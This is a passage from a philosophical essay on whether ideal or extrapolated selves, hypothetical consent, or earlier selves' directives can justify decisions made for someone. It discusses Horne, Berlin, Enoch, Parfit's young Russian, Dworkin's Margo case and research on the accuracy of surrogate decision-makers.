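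His main objection is that a vote would cut Greenie off from her own reasons. She couldn't carry out the calculation, so she would rarely know what she ought to do, let alone in time to do it. Even if someone told her the result, she might feel no inclination to follow it, and this wouldn't make her irrational. The selves who support an action may also do so for different and even incompatible reasons, so the vote wouldn't give Greenie a single argument that she could follow. Two of the selves in the example might want her to become a scientist because they love research, while the terrorists rank it second because a scientist would know which power stations to attack.

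Horne doesn't think this objection is decisive. Citizens often accept an election result without sharing the winners' reasons, and Greenie might do the same. But unlike most citizens, Greenie has no vote in the election that decides her life.

Horne mentions one repair from Nicholas Southwood's work on contractualism, which explains moral principles by what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Southwood wants the agreement to depend on what we are actually like, and models it on advice. Greenie's ideal selves could vote on what to advise someone with her limited time and knowledge. She could then use the result more easily, but she still wouldn't have a vote.

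### Entrusting one of them

Horne prefers what he calls the trusteeship solution. He thinks Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she knew about them all. He asks us to imagine, although it is impossible, that she could look over every candidate and entrust one with authority over her life.

Like Burke's trustee, the chosen self relies on its own judgement of Greenie's interests, with "unfettered discretion" over ends and means. If Greenie chose the climate scientist, she would accept a whole view of how to live as well as the job. If the scientist later wanted her to leave New York and look after her parents, this solution implies that she should go. Greenie might also dislike the thought of years at a computer but accept them once she saw how they fitted into the scientist's plan for her life.

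Horne argues that ideal selves belong to a particular time, so Greenie can't simply choose the scientist and then follow the conservationist's advice without making a mistake, even though both are ideal when she first chooses. Once she has committed herself to the scientist and perhaps begun a degree, her ideal selves are idealised versions of someone who has done those things. A conservationist is still among them only if that self would recommend switching even after allowing for the broken commitment and the wasted effort. This also improves the solution as an account of representation, because if Greenie can choose again as her ideal selves change, she has something like the power to dismiss her trustee, which the democratic solution doesn't give her.

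### Whether a flawed chooser should have the last word

Horne thinks Greenie can pick the self who decides for her, which seems strange if she is too ignorant and inconsistent to decide what to do. He argues that idealisation was meant to prevent mistakes like the one about the petrol, and that none of the candidates makes mistakes of that kind. The remaining options are all reasonable, so he thinks the choice is just "up to us".

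This is convincing when Greenie is choosing between the scientist and the conservationist, because neither knows anything that the other doesn't, and nobody else is in a better position to choose between them. It is less reassuring when the terrorist is a candidate. Horne imagines Greenie looking at this self and realising that it is what she has been looking for all along. He uses the example to show that people wouldn't always choose the most familiar self. Greenie's choice might give the terrorist authority to speak for her, but it can't give anyone permission to kill people, because she has no right to give up their lives.

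Carlsmith raises a different problem with letting people's present attitudes decide how to idealise them. People would then use those attitudes to assess everything else without assessing the attitudes themselves. Someone's choice might depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they read certain books. Horne's solution works only if Greenie has one definite response to the candidates, and he accepts that the original problem remains if she doesn't. If her choice between the scientist and the banker depended on her breakfast, his solution would be hardly better than tossing a coin, which he rejects as a way to choose a life.

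Greenie could try to avoid this by thinking longer before she chose, but that would idealise the chooser too, and different ways of idealising her might lead her to choose different trustees. Horne's reply therefore works best when Greenie has a settled preference that an ordinary change of mood would not alter.

### A choice that never takes place

Greenie will never actually look over all her ideal selves. This may not matter for Horne's main purpose, which is to explain what she has reason to do, because a fact about what she would choose could explain that. But the fact that she would choose an ideal self is only hypothetical consent, and it doesn't appoint that self to represent her. If Greenie's parents correctly worked out that she would choose the climate scientist and enrolled her in a doctoral programme without asking her, they couldn't defend themselves by saying that she had appointed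 the scientist.

Horne points out that people already do something similar to what he proposes. They choose role models, and they turn down powerful jobs because they don't want to become the kind of person who succeeds in them. They also warn friends against choices that might turn them into people they wouldn't like. He takes this as evidence that a practical version of his solution is possible, though he says it would need much more work.

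People actually make these everyday choices, so the choices can give someone else limited authority. Greenie might ask a climate scientist she admires to plan her next year and promise to follow the plan. But she would be choosing from a few lives she only partly understood, and she could stop if the plan made her miserable. The examples therefore support letting people choose whom to follow, but they don't show that a choice Greenie never made, among candidates she never met, gives one of them unfettered discretion over her life.

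### If every candidate repels her

Greenie might reject all her ideal selves. Horne thinks this would be very rare, because every ideal self develops from the person's own desires and values. That is plausible if the candidates are recognisable people with jobs Greenie can imagine doing, but less so if full information changes them drastically. Carlsmith expects a self with truly full information to be so unlike a human being that the original would find its attitudes hard or impossible to understand. Horne hopes that people would recognise even remote ideal selves as better versions of themselves. However, in his dissertation, *Living with ourselves, together* (2023), he follows this paper with a chapter that raises doubts about self-improvement.

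He also argues that a choice among disagreeable options is better than no choice, because it gives people some ownership of their lives. This is true, but choosing among options doesn't mean agreeing to be limited to them, as when a prisoner is allowed to choose his cell. The trusteeship solution doesn't cover the case where Greenie answers "none of them". A theory of reasons may not need to cover it, since people can have reasons to do things they dislike, but if Greenie rejects every candidate, she has appointed nobody to speak for her.

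Finally, Horne suggests that Greenie might come to accept the option because she took part in choosing it and knows it is ideal. That may be true, but people often grow attached to whatever they have chosen. If Greenie would have accepted the banker just as easily, her later approval of the scientist is weak evidence that the scientist represented her when she chose.

Greenie could still learn from her ideal selves without appointing any of them as her trustee. Carlsmith expects some agreement even among selves that develop differently, since few of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If all of Greenie's ideal selves, from the banker to the terrorist, would tell her that the charity she supports does nothing for the environment, she would have a good reason to stop giving it money.

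## Rulers who claim to act for people's real selves

If Greenie's parents enrolled her in a doctoral programme because one of her ideal selves would want it, she could refuse to attend, but a government that makes the same kind of claim about its citizens can imprison those who refuse. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin (1969) explains how rulers have come to describe such coercion as setting people free.

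### How obedience becomes freedom

Berlin distinguishes negative from positive liberty. People have negative liberty to the extent that nobody interferes with what they do. Positive liberty means being one's own master, so it depends on who or what controls a person's life. Berlin thinks this ideal lies behind some of the most just political movements of his time, but he also traces how it became a defence of despotism. The example of the drinker at the bar can illustrate the steps.

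The argument begins by dividing the self. People say they are slaves to their passions, and many have felt one part of themselves restrain another. A drinker who is sometimes ashamed of his drinking may think of himself as a cautious man struggling with a thirsty one.

The next step is to call the cautious man the "real" self. Philosophers have identified this self with reason, with a person's higher nature, or with the part that calculates what will satisfy them in the long run. They describe the rest of the person as a bundle of desires that needs discipline. Berlin adds that some then identify the real self with something larger than any individual, such as a church, a nation or a state.

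Someone else then claims to know what a person's real self wants. The claim sounds plausible because it is sometimes right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Berlin says such cases imply, at most, that people would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the person coercing them.

Finally, the ruler claims that his subjects have already chosen the goal. A government that has banned gin tells a drinker that his real self is teetotal and wants the ban, so the police who pour away his gin are carrying out his wishes and nobody is coercing him. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because the ruler attributes to the drinker the choice of a man he has not become and may never become.

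Berlin doesn't object to all coercion for people's own good, and he accepts that it may sometimes benefit them and even widen their liberty. The government could tell the drinker that it is taking away his gin against his will because gin is killing him. He could then ask what gives it the right. If it instead tells him that he chose the ban, it no longer admits to doing anything that needs a justification. Ben-Moshe's "internal paternalism" appeals to a person's ideal self but still counts as interference, so it still needs a justification.

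Berlin also explains why such rulers dismiss protests. Even Kant, who thought that nobody could do another person's moral reasoning for them, conceded that a law doesn't reduce your rational freedom if you would approve it as a rational being. But a ruler can't consult everyone about every law, so he relies on his own reason, assumes that rational citizens would agree with him, and concludes that those who object are irrational. He can then treat the drinker's complaint about the ban as further proof that the drinker needs it. This danger is also relevant to Yudkowsky's remark about politicians who cite a protester's volition.

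### Rousseau and Fichte

The best-known historical target of this argument is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will, the will that citizens share as members of one community and that aims at their common good. For Rousseau, a fully free citizen obeys this will even when he privately wants something else. Berlin quotes Rousseau's claim that "In giving myself to all, I give myself to none". Rousseau's reasoning is that everyone makes the same sacrifice, so nobody has an interest in harming anyone else.

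Berlin endorses the French liberal Benjamin Constant's reply that even a sovereign made up of everybody can decide to oppress one of its members. Unlike Greenie, Rousseau's citizens share in public power and may one day persuade the others. But a share in making the law doesn't turn a law someone opposed into their own choice.

Berlin takes a blunter version from the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who compared ignorant citizens to children who can't see why they must go to school. Fichte promised them that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". The promise has some basis, since many adults are glad their parents made them go to school. But a ruler who controls people's education can also produce the approval he predicted. Berlin imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they no longer want what he took from them. They may sincerely feel free,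 as Owen Wingrave might have sincerely wanted to enlist, but Berlin thinks the tyrant has created the opposite of political freedom.

### When the ruler is right

The drinker has two objections to the claim that his real self chose the ban. The government may be wrong about what he would want, because he might still like gin after years of reflection. Even if the government is right, he never agreed to let it act for him.

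Berlin thinks that ultimate aims can conflict, and that pursuing one may mean sacrificing another. This is a general reason to expect error from the rulers he criticises, who assume that the aims of all rational people fit into one harmonious pattern, which wise people can see more clearly than others. If Berlin is right, a ruler who looks for the one life a citizen really wants may find several incompatible answers, as Horne did with Greenie.

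Better prediction would help with this objection, at least where there is a definite answer to predict. If the government could forecast with certainty that the drinker would be grateful for the ban after ten sober years, it would no longer be guessing, but he still wouldn't have agreed to the ban. Similarly, a perfect forecast of how someone will vote doesn't count as their vote, and an election official who used it to fill in their ballot would be committing fraud.

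In his discussion of status, Berlin says that people want others to take their will into account because they are entitled to it, even when their purposes are neither rational nor benevolent. They may even prefer bad government by their own group to considerate government by outsiders who don't treat them as equals. Berlin calls this a wish for recognition, which is close to the wish for liberty but not the same. A ruler who knows exactly what would make a subject happy can still deny him this recognition by never asking him what he wants.

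### Mistakes about one's own purposes

The philosopher Charles Taylor answered Berlin in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, which criticises theories that define freedom only as the absence of interference by other people. According to RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011), Taylor replied that people often regard themselves as unfree when they act on their own desires, because they recognise that some desires are worthier than others. His example is a man whose spiteful feelings and words keep him from developing a full relationship with someone he loves. Nobody else is stopping him, but his spite gets in the way of something he cares about more.

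People can also be mistaken about which of their purposes matter most. The spiteful man might tell himself that he is merely honest and values honesty above affection, and he might be wrong. Taylor's reply therefore gives good reason to deny that people always have the final word on what they want most deeply.

It doesn't follow that anyone else has the final word, still less the right to enforce it. A friend may see the man's spite more clearly than he does, which would give him a reason to listen to her. But she would still face Estlund's question about what makes her boss. She can also be mistaken about her own purposes, including her reasons for wanting to run his life.

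The Portuguese article *O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* ("What is wrong with positive liberty?") argues that Taylor's account leads back to the problems Berlin identified. It would if whoever best understood a person's purposes had the right to impose them. But Taylor's example supports only the claim that people can misunderstand themselves, and we can accept that without giving anyone the right to impose purposes on them.

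### Consent that nobody gave

A ruler appeals to hypothetical consent when he admits that citizens haven't agreed to his rule but insists that they would under the right conditions. John Rawls made a famous appeal of this kind with his original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a hypothetical perspective from which people's representatives agree on principles of justice. Rawls didn't think anyone had actually made this agreement.

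Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If someone signs a contract after misjudging his own interests, his signature is still a strong reason to hold him to it, but a hypothetical contract has no signature to provide that reason. You might have agreed to certain rules if someone had asked you before a game, but that doesn't make it fair to enforce them on you halfway through.

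Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, takes this objection seriously, because giving consent is exercising a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water under other conditions. He also discusses a second objection, that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. The objection runs as follows:

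1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her reasons for wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons for wanting to live.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and if they would all have the same biological effect, its solubility explains that effect better than any one structure does. The patient might likewise consent because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't need to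 know which. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would consent, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent helps explain why it is permissible.

This reply works best when the imagined change is small, such as being awake or knowing that a bridge is unsafe. Enoch thinks it may fail when we ask what a citizen would accept if he were rational, unless "rational" only means good at achieving the ends he already has. We may first have to decide what there is good reason to accept before we can know what a rational citizen would accept, so his imagined consent adds nothing. Extrapolated selves raise the same problem. If we define an extrapolated self as always recognising good reasons, we learn from its agreement only that the reasons are good.

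### Refusals that matter more than others

Enoch then asks when hypothetical consent matters, by comparing five patients who need blood. A Christian Scientist refuses a transfusion because of her religion, and another patient refuses because he is terrified of needles. Two more are just like them but unconscious, and would have refused if awake. The fifth is also unconscious but would gladly have accepted.

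Enoch thinks doctors may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that, whether the patients are conscious or not, it is worse to give blood to the Christian Scientist than to the patient who is afraid of needles. We can't explain this difference by what the two unconscious patients would have said if awake, because both would have refused. We also can't explain it by what they would have said if rational, because Enoch stipulates that rationality would have removed the woman's faith as well as the man's fear.

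His explanation is that the Christian Scientist's refusal comes from a deeper part of her. She wants to keep her desire to refuse and regards it as part of who she is. Giving her blood is therefore "an assault on the self", even if it would be good for her. The anxious man, by contrast, may want to be rid of his fear, as Taylor's spiteful man may want to be rid of his spite. On Enoch's view, hypothetical consent can matter when the imagined conditions bring out the desires people identify with and filter out those they feel alienated from.

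This supports much less idealisation than many theories use. If becoming wiser would make the Christian Scientist lose her faith, her wiser self's consent would not remove Enoch's objection to treating her. Similarly, the government can't defend its ban by pointing to a teetotal version of the drinker if the drinker doesn't object to his own taste for gin.

To test whether her hypothetical consent adds anything to her deep commitments, Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is deeply committed to his religion but would ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. His commitments count against the transfusion, while his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch is unsure what the right answer is, but he thinks the case differs both from one where the believer would hold firm and from one where the patient has no religious objection. He concludes that commitments and hypothetical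 consent both matter. The support for this conclusion is tentative, since it rests on a judgement about an unusual case that Enoch himself finds difficult.

### The patient who can answer

Presumed consent seems to be enough for giving blood to an unconscious patient who would gladly accept it. Suppose a second patient is awake and refuses blood because he is afraid of needles, although he wants to live and wishes he weren't afraid. His deepest commitments may be the same as the first patient's, but he can make the decision himself and has made it.

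Enoch explains this difference by separating two reasons for caring about autonomy. One is non-alienation, the ability to live by your own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, having the last say over certain matters. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. His deep commitments are not at stake, and he understands her concern. But if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because whether to salt his dinner is his decision, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

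Hypothetical consent can therefore answer a concern about non-alienation but not one about sovereignty. Enoch borrows another example from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Taking it could wrong him even if you correctly predicted that he would say yes.

People sometimes have to act on someone's behalf before they can ask what he wants. Berlin notes that John Stuart Mill would allow someone to stop a man by force from crossing a collapsing bridge if there was no time to warn him. In Enoch's version, the two people may not share a language, and an interpreter is on the way. The man is trying to cross, but he hasn't decided to cross a dangerous bridge, because he thinks it is safe. It therefore seems right to hold him back until the interpreter arrives. After that, no one needs to presume what he wants, because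 he can tell them.

This makes one of Enoch's remarks hard to accept. He says that if the anxious patient who is refusing blood loses consciousness, the main problem with treating him has been solved. But falling asleep doesn't cancel a man's refusal to sell his house. Unlike a patient who arrives unconscious, who may have left no decision to respect, this patient has clearly refused. It may still be right to save his life, but the doctor can't claim to be deciding for someone who left no decision.

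Many people seem to give similar weight to a person's actual decision. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities' *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, the abstract of a talk, reports studies in which ordinary people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of deciding, even if the decision wasn't rational or authentic. The studies concern consent rather than refusal, and a common opinion may be wrong. Enoch (2020) warns in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that actual consent, although extremely important, is often suspicious. But if we suspect that someone agreed only because of pressure, we have a reason to remove the pressure and ask again, not to replace their answer with a hypothetical one.

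Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics, where people care about who decides as well as what is decided. He accepts that fitting everyone's deep commitments counts in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictatorship that follows those commitments without giving people a say is still a dictatorship, and he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". If a government could forecast what the drinker would think of gin after reflection, it would do better to show him the forecast and ask for his vote.

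## Earlier selves, later selves and patients

The teetotal drinker whose wishes the government cites is only a forecast and may never exist. But people do change, and then both versions are real at different times. The earlier version can sign a document or ask for a promise, and the later one can object. Unlike any of Greenie's ideal selves, the earlier version has actually given an instruction. It is less clear whether a wife or a doctor should still follow that instruction once the person has changed.

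### The Russian's promise

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks her to revoke the document as only "his corrupted later self".

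In an earlier version of the story, in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man says only "later self". By adding "corrupted" in the later version, he judges that self in advance. He might be right, but he could also change his mind because he came to believe that the peasants would be better off with wages than with land, and it isn't obvious that this would mean he had been corrupted.

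In middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise. Most people think anyone of sound mind can always cancel a promise made to him. The wording of the promise can't prevent this. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The rule is different when something clouds a person's judgement. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she may refuse even when you beg, because you are addicted. But Parfit supposes that the wife has no such doubts about her husband's judgement.

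She can then refuse only if she thinks that her husband is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for this. Memory, intention and character connect people to their past, strongly or weakly. When these connections have become much weaker, Parfit thinks we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife loves the young man she married and feels that she would betray him by doing what her husband asks. On this view, it is as if she had promised a man that she would help his children and he had since died, so nobody is left who could release her.

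Parfit admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. A man who robbed a bank this morning can't plausibly blame the robbery on a past self. But Parfit thinks the wife's view may express more of the truth about her marriage than simply saying that her husband is the same person.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that if the middle-aged husband is a different self, and so can't release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Someone might defend the young man by saying that a father may give away an estate his son hoped to inherit. But the father owns his estate, while the young Russian hasn't inherited the land yet and can give it away only if he is the same person as the older man who will inherit it.

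Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over the intervening years, which he puts at about twenty. If she has changed as much as her husband, her younger self's promise no longer binds her, and neither do her marriage vows. If she has stayed the same and he has in effect died, she is his widow, and a document that requires his wife's consent gives her no power to revoke it. Beck uses these results to show how hard it would be to make any long-term promise if promises held only between selves.

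One of Beck's objections, which doesn't depend on such puzzles, is that the husband has lost his socialism but still has many of his old memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to her young husband as a whole, "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so Beck concludes that the older man keeps some entitlement to release her. This seems right, but it doesn't tell her what to do, because she can't revoke part of the document to match the part of her husband that remains.

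### Why the later self doesn't automatically prevail

The husband might argue that he should decide because he has twenty more years of experience. Parfit gives reasons to doubt this, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and he expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If these were mere preferences, he might be wise to keep open the path to a respectable middle age. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, he can't give them the same weight as the values he thinks are justified.

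The young Russian might expect to become wiser as he gets older. Parfit replies that if you can predict a change of mind and believe it will be an improvement, you have "in effect already changed" your mind. The young Russian can foresee that he may lose his socialism, but he hasn't lost it, so he evidently doesn't expect better reasons to change his mind. Such pessimism is sometimes justified, since Parfit notes that people often lose their ideals and their judgement, and that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions. He thinks neither growing wiser nor growing less wise is generally more likely.

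The young man may still be arrogant to trust his present opinions so much. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but he points out that if the young man should doubt himself, he should give equal weight to the ideals of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, without favoring those of his older self.

What the husband has learned matters more than when he learned it. If he has discovered that a mistake in the document would give the land to a swindler instead of the peasants, his younger self would want his wife to revoke it, just as the man at the bar would want to know that his glass contained petrol. But suppose the husband has learned how pleasant it is to own a country house. He is again better informed, but his younger self asked for the promise because he feared that this kind of knowledge would change him. His wife therefore has good reason to ask why he changed his mind before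 she decides whether to keep her promise.

### Margo and the document she might have signed

The Russian can answer his wife's question, but a patient with dementia may not be able to explain what has changed. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries without being able to follow them and painted the same picture repeatedly, but Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

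A document like this is an advance directive, an instruction about medical care for a time when the patient can no longer decide. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already argued that doctors should respect such instructions. He begins by asking why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, doctors would have little reason to follow Margo's directive, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never encountered.

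But Dworkin rejects this answer because we also respect choices that people believe are against their own interests. Many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment he needs because he thinks others need it more. On what Dworkin calls the integrity view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. On this view, a patient with serious dementia has no right to have her present choices respected as autonomous, because she has lost the general ability to direct her life by a coherent set of values. She still has a right to have others act in her best interests. She also keeps what Dworkin calls precedent autonomy, the right to have others follow decisions she made while competent, because how her life ends is part of the life she was trying to shape.

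Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood, even if he later asks for it. If the man begs for blood while he is in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, and he will be appalled once he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy. The man wants blood and will regret it in both cases, but only in the first could he still change his own mind.

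Dworkin admits that this reasoning has "austere consequences", since it implies that a demented patient's autonomy requires others to let him die even when he pleads to live. Dworkin accepts that doctors may find this impossible, or may have other good reasons to save such a patient, but insists they would then be acting against the patient's autonomy.

The case of the Jehovah's Witness supports this conclusion less firmly than Dworkin suggests. The deranged man will recover and his doctors will have to face him, whereas Margo will never recover and reproach anyone for curing her pneumonia. Dworkin would reply that the man's later regret only confirms that he hadn't changed his mind while he was competent, and the same may be true of Margo. But many people who would withhold the blood may be thinking of the man after he recovers, and they needn't feel the same way about a patient who never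 will.

### Whether her old interests are still hers

Dworkin's second argument is about Margo's good rather than her right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he separates experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They lapse when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child. Critical interests are interests in what a person values actually coming about, whether or not she experiences it. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has such an interest in its survival, and Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest. If she once thought that living with dementia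 would degrade her, she had a critical interest in avoiding it, and Dworkin thinks she still has that interest although she no longer understands it.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a decision can affect only the patient's present and future. On this view, Margo may once have wanted something else, and it may be sad that she won't get it, but her doctors have to decide how to treat her as she is now. In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, Dresser again defended respect for an incompetent patient's current interests.

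The sailor's boat shows that Dresser's first claim is too strong, because people can do now what someone wanted in the past. But preserving the boat takes nothing from the sailor, who is dead, whereas following Margo's directive would take away the rest of a life she enjoys. Dworkin therefore needs to show both that her old interest has survived and that it outweighs her present ones. He says the interests people define for themselves while autonomous are their most important ones, but his critics dispute this.

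Seana Shiffrin thinks an important part of autonomy is being able to control your own experiences by making choices. On that view, Margo's choices deserve protection as long as she can make any. Dworkin's defenders can answer that choosing a sandwich is a much smaller exercise of autonomy than deciding how to live.

Agnieszka Jaworska, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues for a threshold between these two. She points out that Dworkin's definition of autonomy combines two abilities, having genuine values and acting on them. Alzheimer's disease can take away the second and leave the first. A patient in its middle stages may still care about her family and believe in helping others, but be too forgetful and confused to work out how to act on these values. Jaworska thinks such a patient's present values should guide her care, and that other people should help her act on them. If she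 once prized her independence but now cares only about her children, her surrogate (the person who makes medical decisions for her) should be guided by her concern for her children.

This is a persuasive account of patients who still have values, because we don't usually think that needing help to act on our values makes them less our own. It applies to Margo only if something still matters to her, and her happiness alone doesn't settle whether anything does. Jaworska also argues that, for patients who can no longer value anything, a few years of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the interest in staying alive is more vital and is one the patient has now. This would favour giving Margo the antibiotics even if she were such a patient, but Jaworska regards the argument as controversial.

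### The directive's author as someone else

Dresser also raised the possibility that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. On some theories, personal identity requires psychological continuity, which severe dementia can break. Margo would then be a new person in the same body, and the directive would be a stranger's instruction to let her die. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he conceded that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

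The Russian's wife says that her husband has become someone else and concludes that she must follow the young man's instruction. Dresser's objection starts from a similar claim about Margo but reaches the opposite conclusion. Beck's first criticism helps explain why the conclusions differ. If two selves are separate, the later one can't cancel the earlier one's arrangements, but the earlier one had no right to make arrangements for the later one. The objection is therefore stronger against a directive about Margo's body than against a promise about land.

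Philosophers have defended the directive in several ways. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock agree that nobody may control the affairs of another person, but they argue that someone with very severe dementia may no longer be a person in the relevant sense. They think her predecessor would then have something like a property right over her, as people have a say over what happens to their corpses. The comparison is hard to accept because the patient, unlike a corpse, can enjoy painting. David DeGrazia doubts that the patient is a new individual, since a human being might lose the abilities of a person and still survive as a simpler conscious mind.

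According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan thinks people should care less about their future selves as their psychological connections to those selves weaken, so he doesn't need to decide whether Margo is numerically the same individual. If he is right, Margo's old interests no longer count for much as her own. He still sides with the earlier self, because she was rational and autonomous and her part of the life was longer and more unified. He also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live, which is hard to believe of someone as contented as Margo.

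### What a patient would have chosen

Most patients leave no document as clear as the one that Dworkin gave Margo. For these patients, law and medicine rely on substituted judgment, a standard that asks a surrogate to work out what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if she had been able to decide. The alternative is the best interests standard, which asks what would be good for her. In its traditional form it asks what a reasonable person would want, and gives weight to general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual order of priority:

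1. Follow the patient's advance directive, if there is one.
2. If there isn't, use what people know of her past decisions and values to make a substituted judgment.
3. If nobody knows enough about her values, or if she was never competent, decide in her best interests.

In the United States, the Quinlan and Cruzan court cases helped establish that patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) also notes that the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 required that patients learn that they could record such wishes.

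Substituted judgment relies on a kind of extrapolated self, since the surrogate imagines the patient with her ability to decide restored. But restoring Margo's intellect might also restore her horror of losing it. The imagined Margo would then be much closer to the woman who signed the directive than to the woman who is painting, and would answer accordingly.

Dworkin accepts precedent autonomy but refuses to extend it to substituted judgment. He mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity. The argument may have shown what such a man would probably have wanted, but the patient had made no decision. Dworkin thinks autonomy lets people construct their own lives, but doesn't let others construct the life that seems to fit them best. People make the same objection to hypothetical consent, and Dworkin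 makes it even though he thinks a real decision can bind doctors for years. He still allows surrogates to use a patient's habits as evidence of what is good for him.

Researchers test surrogates by putting the same question separately to them and to patients who can still answer. The study *Substituted judgment* asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation in their current health, and whether they would want it if they had progressive dementia. It compared the patients' answers with what their close relatives and primary care providers thought they would choose.

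*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this general kind, with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's preference 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

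In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, who co-wrote the review, says that patients' preferences are less clear in scenarios that radically change their mental state, and that surrogates misjudge them. People are also unsure what they would want if they had Alzheimer's disease. Surrogates may therefore make some of their errors because the patient had no settled preference to predict.

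Even perfectly accurate predictions in these studies wouldn't resolve Margo's case. The researchers compared each prediction with what a competent patient said about an imagined future. A surrogate who predicted every answer correctly would know exactly what the earlier Margo wanted, but Dresser and Jaworska dispute whether those wishes should still control her care.

The results weaken one common reason for asking relatives, that they know what the patient would say, but not the other, that the patient may have asked a particular person to decide. If a woman appoints her sister even though she knows her doctor would predict her answers better, the sister has a standing that the doctor lacks. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than others in these studies, but people may choose a surrogate because they trust her with a decision they can't foresee.

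### Mr. R. and his earlier values

Unlike Margo, Mr. R., Ben-Moshe's paralysed rider, has full capacity to make the decision. A few days after the accident, once his doctors had explained his condition, he asked them to disconnect his ventilator. But two years earlier, when considering this very possibility, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life. He had also told her that she and the children mattered most to him.

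Dworkin's argument for precedent autonomy gives the doctors no reason to refuse to take Mr. R. off the ventilator. Like the Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood while in his right mind, Mr. R. can still change his mind, and he has. An intern who wants to keep him on the ventilator has to argue that the trauma has made him lose touch with his own values.

Ben-Moshe describes two selves the intern might appeal to. The true self consists of a person's stable core values, which are the ones he holds most strongly and the most central to his other beliefs. Evidence about it usually comes from the past, such as what Mr. R. told his wife. The ideal self is the present self with a fuller imagination or more coherent values, and evidence about it usually concerns what the person might come to think. For instance, Mr. R. might ask to die as soon as possible but also say he most wants to see his son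 get married next year. His ideal self would have noticed that these two wishes conflict.

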